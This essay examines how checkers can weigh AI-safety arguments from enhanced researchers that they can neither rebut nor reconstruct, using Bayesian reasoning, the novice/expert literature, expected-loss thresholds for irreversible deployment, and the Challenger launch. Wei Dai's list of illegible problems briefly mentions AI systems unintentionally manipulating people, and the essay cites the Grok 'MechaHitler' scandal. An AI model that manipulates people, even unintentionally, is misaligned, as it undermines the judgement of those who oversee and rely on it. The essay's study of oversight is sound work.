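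Suppose, as an invented example of how much machine checking could help, that half of all unsound arguments contain a bad inference and half a bad definition or premise. Checkers miss 40 per cent of both kinds and pass 80 per cent of sound arguments, so the ratio of the pass rate for sound arguments to that for unsound ones is 2. If a proof assistant catches every bad inference, only 20 per cent of unsound arguments pass and the ratio rises to 4. But an enhanced researcher would probably run the proof assistant before submitting anything. She would then submit fewer flawed arguments, but all the remaining flaws would be in definitions and premises, and the ratio for the human check would be 2 again. To raise it, the checkers would have to use the time saved on inferences to get better at finding what a definition leaves out.

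## What to do with an argument one can neither rebut nor reconstruct

Suppose an enhanced researcher has written a long argument that a powerful AI system is safe to deploy. A checker has studied it for a year and found no flaw, but he can't rebuild the middle third, which uses concepts the researcher invented. A proof assistant can't help because the difficult parts are premises about how the system will behave. The researcher tells him that a great deal depends on his answer and that he must give it soon. He could refuse to let the argument change his view, trust her because of what he knows about her, or base the decision on how bad a mistake would be.

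### Refusing to be moved

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (first published in 2013), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends refusing to be persuaded by arguments one cannot rebut. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rewrites ancient history, and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to those. He stopped going back and forth only when he read other cranks. Some were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, but they traced Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit or a meteor strike, and they couldn't all be right. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the archaeology professors.

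He justifies this with Bayes' rule. If false arguments on a subject sound as convincing to him as true ones, his pass-rate ratio is 1. Being convinced by an argument is then no evidence that it is true, and he should keep his prior opinion. He thinks most people are right to behave this way most of the time, because otherwise any politician or swindler could talk them into anything.

A checker could turn Alexander's escape into a test. Enhanced researchers would write the best cases they could for five incompatible answers to the same question. If the checker found four of them convincing, at least three of those would be false, and he would know that his sense of conviction was a poor guide on that subject. This test works even if nobody knows the right answer, whereas a test with planted flaws requires someone to know where the flaws are.

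However, Bayes' rule supports a milder response than the one Alexander describes, refusing to admit the slightest possibility that the other person is right. If 80 per cent of an enhanced researcher's conclusions are sound, a checker who ignores her argument should still think this one 80 per cent likely to be true. Alexander could also rely on the consensus of a profession that had studied ancient history for generations. There is no comparable consensus about superintelligence, so the checker's starting opinion will depend largely on what he thinks of the researcher.

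A person can be right to refuse an argument they can't rebut. A commenter on the essay cites *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation. Nearly everyone involved found the legal and scientific arguments for it convincing, and the only dissenter, Pierce Butler, gave no reasons. He may just have been following his Catholic faith. One case picked with hindsight also can't show that such refusals are usually right.

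Refusal also blocks conclusions that are true and urgent, an objection Alexander grants. He says people who lack his defence are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong. The claim that AI could destroy humanity once sounded about as strange as Velikovsky's theories. Alexander approves of doctors who ignore exciting new studies until reviewers have sifted them, but those doctors can expect more studies, while a checker with a few months to decide cannot.

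Well-informed people already seem to resist each other's arguments about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records, discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and neither side moved the other much. At least one side must have kept a poor estimate, though the tournament doesn't show which.

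### Trusting the researcher

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that people can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, or even understanding it, if they have good reason to believe that someone else has good reasons. Its main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. One group then spent about 60 more analysing a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. A legibility requirement that each checker reconstruct such a result alone would rule out a good deal of modern science.

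Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layman may raise objections, but only experts can judge whether they are any good, and he may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems right to him. He can reasonably refuse to defer if he suspects that the expert is biased, lying, covering for colleagues or unwilling to admit a mistake. Hardwig thought these suspicions mattered less among experts, since they can test each other's arguments and will discover the bias.

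His case for deference has a condition that alignment may not meet. He held that experts' views are more reliable where long inquiry is an effective way to settle the question. Long inquiry is effective in particle physics, where one of the 99 authors expected another group to produce a better measurement within three years. Part of the checker's task is to find out whether years of thinking about superintelligence are similarly effective.

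In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman wanted something better than the blind trust he thought Hardwig had left people with. He listed five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, other experts' opinion of them, their interests and biases, and their track records. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), Neil Levy replied that novices can't apply the list reliably without the expertise they lack.

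A novice who can't judge two experts' arguments can still notice whether each expert answers the other's points. If one expert rebuts every point her rival makes and he rebuts none of hers, Goldman takes this as some sign that she knows more. Goldman puts much less weight on speed and fluency, which coaching can produce. Levy objects that a well-prepared debater will outperform any genuine expert who isn't also good at debating. An enhanced researcher would probably out-argue unenhanced critics whether she was right or wrong, so her victories would be informative only if her opponent were also enhanced.

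Agreement from other experts is worth less than a head count suggests. Suppose a colleague endorses one of the researcher's conclusions. Goldman showed that his endorsement should multiply the odds that the conclusion is true by

$$\frac{P(\text{he endorses it} \mid \text{she believes it and it is true})}{P(\text{he endorses it} \mid \text{she believes it and it is false})}$$

If a colleague endorses 80 per cent of a researcher's true conclusions and 80 per cent of her false ones, his support for a conclusion is no evidence that it is true. If he endorses only 40 per cent of the false ones, his support doubles the odds that it is true. Goldman's extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own belief. A colleague who starts from the researcher's reasons rather than working separately can still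 be useful, provided that he looks for objections she missed and would drop the conclusion if he found a good one.

Levy objects that outsiders can't tell when experts defer to each other too much, because good science requires a lot of deference. Checkers might at least be able to measure excessive deference in a small cohort. They could give its members flawed arguments, some under a respected colleague's name and some under a stranger's, and compare how often the members accept each kind.

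Goldman treats degrees and professional ratings as another form of agreement, since examiners pass people who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners consider fundamental. A university could certify that an enhanced researcher knew as much about machine learning as an ordinary professor, but not that she was right where she had gone beyond the professors. Only other enhanced researchers could certify that, and checkers would then have to decide whether to trust them.

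Looking into a researcher's interests takes much less technical knowledge than evaluating their argument. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. An institution could forbid enhanced researchers to own shares in AI companies, but it would have more trouble with a bias the whole cohort shared, such as a wish to show that their enhancement was worthwhile. Levy adds that in public disputes each side accuses the other of corrupt motives, and outsiders can't easily weigh the accusations. Looking for bias may also miss honest mistakes.

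Levy concludes that people can use Goldman's criteria only to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. Someone who starts out trusting the wrong people will use the same criteria to find more of them. Trained alignment researchers should do better than Levy's novices, and he allows that choosing between experts' answers may take less expertise than working out an answer. But alignment researchers would also be novices about concepts that the enhanced researcher had just invented.

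### Whether a good record carries over

Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of expertise. In 2000, only someone with special knowledge could say whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and check. A person who is repeatedly right about such things must know something, even if onlookers have no idea how she does it.

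Critics of legibility norms point out that an unexplained hunch can have a track record. In one of their examples, a man doubts that a system for organising tasks would help a particular person. He can't say why, but he thinks the feeling comes from meeting about a hundred people on courses, and his similar feelings have been right more than half the time. A listener can use this information to decide how much weight to give his doubt, even without an argument to reconstruct.

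Nobody can directly check a claim about superintelligence before the answer matters. Levy observes that when a track record is clear, people have usually already used it to settle the dispute. Checkers would therefore have to rely on the researcher's track record on other questions, which may not help them much.

In *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's participants on the 38 questions that had known answers by then. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views about threats to humanity by 2100, so someone who wanted to side with the most accurate forecasters could not have used these scores to choose a side.

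This is weak evidence that skill doesn't carry over, because the questions may not have measured skill well. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change. An enhanced researcher's record might be too good for luck to explain.

A researcher's track record could still be on the wrong subject. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent worked with people who put it at 0.12 per cent to find the questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds the most. They expected one of the best questions to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by about one point. If that is typical, a researcher could answer many such questions correctly without settling much about the long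 run.

A simple calculation shows why more successes of the same kind may hardly help. Suppose a researcher has been right about 95 per cent of checkable questions. If her skill carries over to superintelligence, she is 95 per cent likely to be right there too. If it doesn't, she is no better than ordinary researchers, and say one in five of their proposals is sound. A checker who considers both possibilities equally likely should be

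$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.20 = 57.5\%$$

confident in her conclusion. A perfect record would raise this only to 60 per cent. She would do more to raise it by predicting how a safety method would perform on each new model before anyone trained it, and staying accurate as the models became much more capable. That still leaves the step to a system that nobody can safely test.

### Letting the stakes decide

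If the checker is about 60 per cent confident and can't do better, he still has to decide what to allow. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued that the evidence people should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that.

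Some philosophers reply that the stakes should affect what people do but not what they believe. A checker can accept that and still use Rudner's idea, because he can permit something without being convinced that the argument for it is sound. Let $p$ be the probability that it is sound, $A$ the loss from wrongly accepting it and $B$ the loss from wrongly rejecting it. The expected loss is $(1-p)A$ if he accepts and $pB$ if he rejects, so he should accept when

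$$p > \frac{A}{A+B}$$

Suppose the researcher wants to run an experiment on a small model in a sealed laboratory. If the checker wrongly accepts her argument, the laboratory wastes two months. If the checker wrongly rejects it, research falls six months behind. Now suppose she also wants to deploy a powerful system that nobody could recall. Wrongly rejecting her argument for deployment would delay the system's benefits by ten months, and wrongly accepting it would cause a disaster as bad as losing 1,000 months.

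| | Reversible experiment | Irreversible deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from wrongly accepting | 2 | 1,000 |
| Loss from wrongly rejecting | 6 | 10 |
| Confidence needed to accept | 25% | 99% |
| Expected loss from accepting at 60% confidence | 0.8 | 400 |
| Expected loss from rejecting at 60% confidence | 3.6 | 6 |

The checker should therefore allow the experiment and refuse the deployment, even though he is equally confident in both arguments and can reconstruct neither. The figures are invented, and 1,000 months is far too low a figure for the end of humanity. A higher figure would push the confidence needed for deployment even closer to 100 per cent.

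This approach works only if the experiment is reversible. A sealed test stops being reversible if the seal fails, so checkers should insist on reconstructing the argument for the seal, which is a matter of more ordinary engineering. An author could also divide a deployment into many small steps that each look easy to undo. Checkers would need to identify the last step they could reverse and apply the 99 per cent standard there.

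The researcher may answer that refusing is also dangerous. Suppose she says that a rival is about to deploy a system with a 30 per cent chance of causing the same disaster, and that only deploying hers first would prevent it. Rejecting her argument now has an expected loss of at least $0.3 \times 1{,}000 = 300$, whether or not the argument is sound. Her claim about the rival has lowered the confidence needed to accept from 99 to about 70 per cent, although her safety argument is no better than before.

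She could be right about the rival, since such races do happen. But anyone who wants approval for a weak argument has a reason to exaggerate the danger of waiting. Checkers should get their evidence of urgency from people who don't know which proposal it would help, and ask whether anyone could stop the rival another way.

Alexander mentions Pascal's Mugging, an extreme case of this weakness. A stranger threatens to use magic to harm a vast number of people unless a passer-by hands over his wallet. However unlikely the story is, the stranger can name a number so large that refusing seems to have the greater expected loss. Alexander has never heard a coherent argument against this reasoning or met anyone who lives by it. A checker who accepts whatever stakes an author claims can be manipulated in the same way, so he should demand more evidence for the stakes the larger they are claimed to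 be.

### Safety problems that decision-makers can't see

A strict legibility requirement would set aside every argument that checkers can't reconstruct, whatever the stakes. Suppose 80 of a researcher's 100 conclusions are true, and checkers reconstruct 40 of the true ones and two of the false ones. They then set aside 58 conclusions, of which 40 (69 per cent) are true. People mostly lose time if they set aside a true proposal to build something, but if they set aside a true warning, they may go ahead with what the researcher warned against.

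Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that this kind of blindness can make ordinary safety work harmful. He calls a safety problem *legible* if it is obvious or understandable to company leaders and policymakers. An *illegible* problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. (He is asking only whether leaders can see that a problem exists, which is less demanding than reconstructing an argument.) His reasoning goes like this:

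1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system while they can see an unsolved safety problem.
2. They can't see the illegible problems, so those don't hold them back.
3. Solving the legible problems therefore brings deployment forward.
4. That leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

For example, suppose researchers need ten years to solve the legible problems and fifteen to solve the illegible ones. Leaders deploy after ten years, with five years of work left on the illegible problems. If enhanced researchers solve the legible problems in four years and nobody speeds up work on the others, leaders deploy with eleven years of work left. Dai concludes that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

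Several commenters doubted the first step of Dai's argument, that leaders will delay deployment over problems they can plainly see. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" scandal involving its chatbot, Grok. If such problems don't stop leaders, solving them won't hasten deployment. Dai answered that his argument still applies to any problems that would delay a launch. He also discusses a counterargument he attributes to Paul Christiano, that solving today's legible problems may teach researchers what they need for the harder ones.

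The commenter who cited the Pentagon contract also suspected that people neglect many of these problems for good reason. Dai had at first given no examples, because he expected most readers to misunderstand them or dismiss them as unreal. He later listed some in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), including AI systems that manipulate people unintentionally and people who are corrupted by the power AI gives them. His reason for withholding examples is plausible, but someone whose problem was imaginary could give the same reason.

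Dai advises leaders to assume that important problems exist which neither they nor their advisers can see. A strict rule about warnings would encourage the opposite assumption, because enhanced researchers would report only the dangers they could explain step by step, and would probably solve many of those quickly. Leaders would see the list of known problems shrink and conclude that the system was nearly safe, even though the list left out the dangers nobody could explain.

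### A lower bar for warnings

A legibility requirement doesn't have to cover warnings, but an institution can easily start demanding proof from whoever raises one. The night before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 Celsius), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. They feared that the cold would keep the rubber O-rings from sealing the rockets' joints properly.

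Before the Challenger launch, NASA repeatedly asked one of Thiokol's engineers to quantify his concerns, and he couldn't. Allan McDonald of Thiokol later told the Presidential Commission that NASA had found the temperature data inconclusive and asked the company to reassess its advice against launching in the cold. The data were mixed, because one of the worst leaks of hot gas past a seal had occurred on one of the warmest launches. Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice, NASA launched the shuttle, and all seven crew members died.

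According to the Presidential Commission, NASA had classed the O-rings since 1982 as a part that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Because a failure would be so much worse than a delay, the engineers should not have had to prove that launching was dangerous. But the case is famous because it ended in disaster, so it doesn't show how many similar worries were groundless.

The expected-loss calculation supports a much lower bar for warnings. In the deployment example, pausing for a false warning costs 10 and ignoring a true one costs 1,000. The checker should pause if the chance that the warning is right exceeds

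$$\frac{10}{10+1{,}000} \approx 1\%$$

A 1 per cent chance of disaster is enough to make deployment the worse choice, which is why assurances of safety must meet a 99 per cent standard. For the same reason, a warning of disaster needs only a 1 per cent chance of being right to justify not deploying, and a hunch from an enhanced researcher with a good record could easily meet that threshold.

If an unexplained warning were enough to pause a deployment, almost anyone could issue one, and people could abuse this. A researcher could block a rival laboratory with repeated vague warnings, or a cohort could use them to gain a veto over every decision. If only one warning in 200 were right, each pause might lose about 10 units of value and save an average of 5. Checkers would need to know how often a researcher's warnings proved correct, but they often couldn't find out, because nobody learns whether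 a system was dangerous if it is never deployed.

A researcher's warning that nobody can reconstruct could justify a pause of a few months while she and others look for a test or a clearer explanation. She would need new evidence to extend the pause. The institution could keep a public count of each researcher's warnings and give little weight to warnings from people who would profit from the delay.

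An author can also phrase an assurance as a warning. Someone who says "It would be catastrophic not to deploy my system" is asking people to do something they can't undo. How strong a case an author needs should therefore depend on the action they want. A hunch can be enough to justify waiting or investigating, provided that waiting is reversible. It may not be if it means switching off a system that already protects people from some other danger, and an author who asks for that needs as strong a case as one who asks for deployment.
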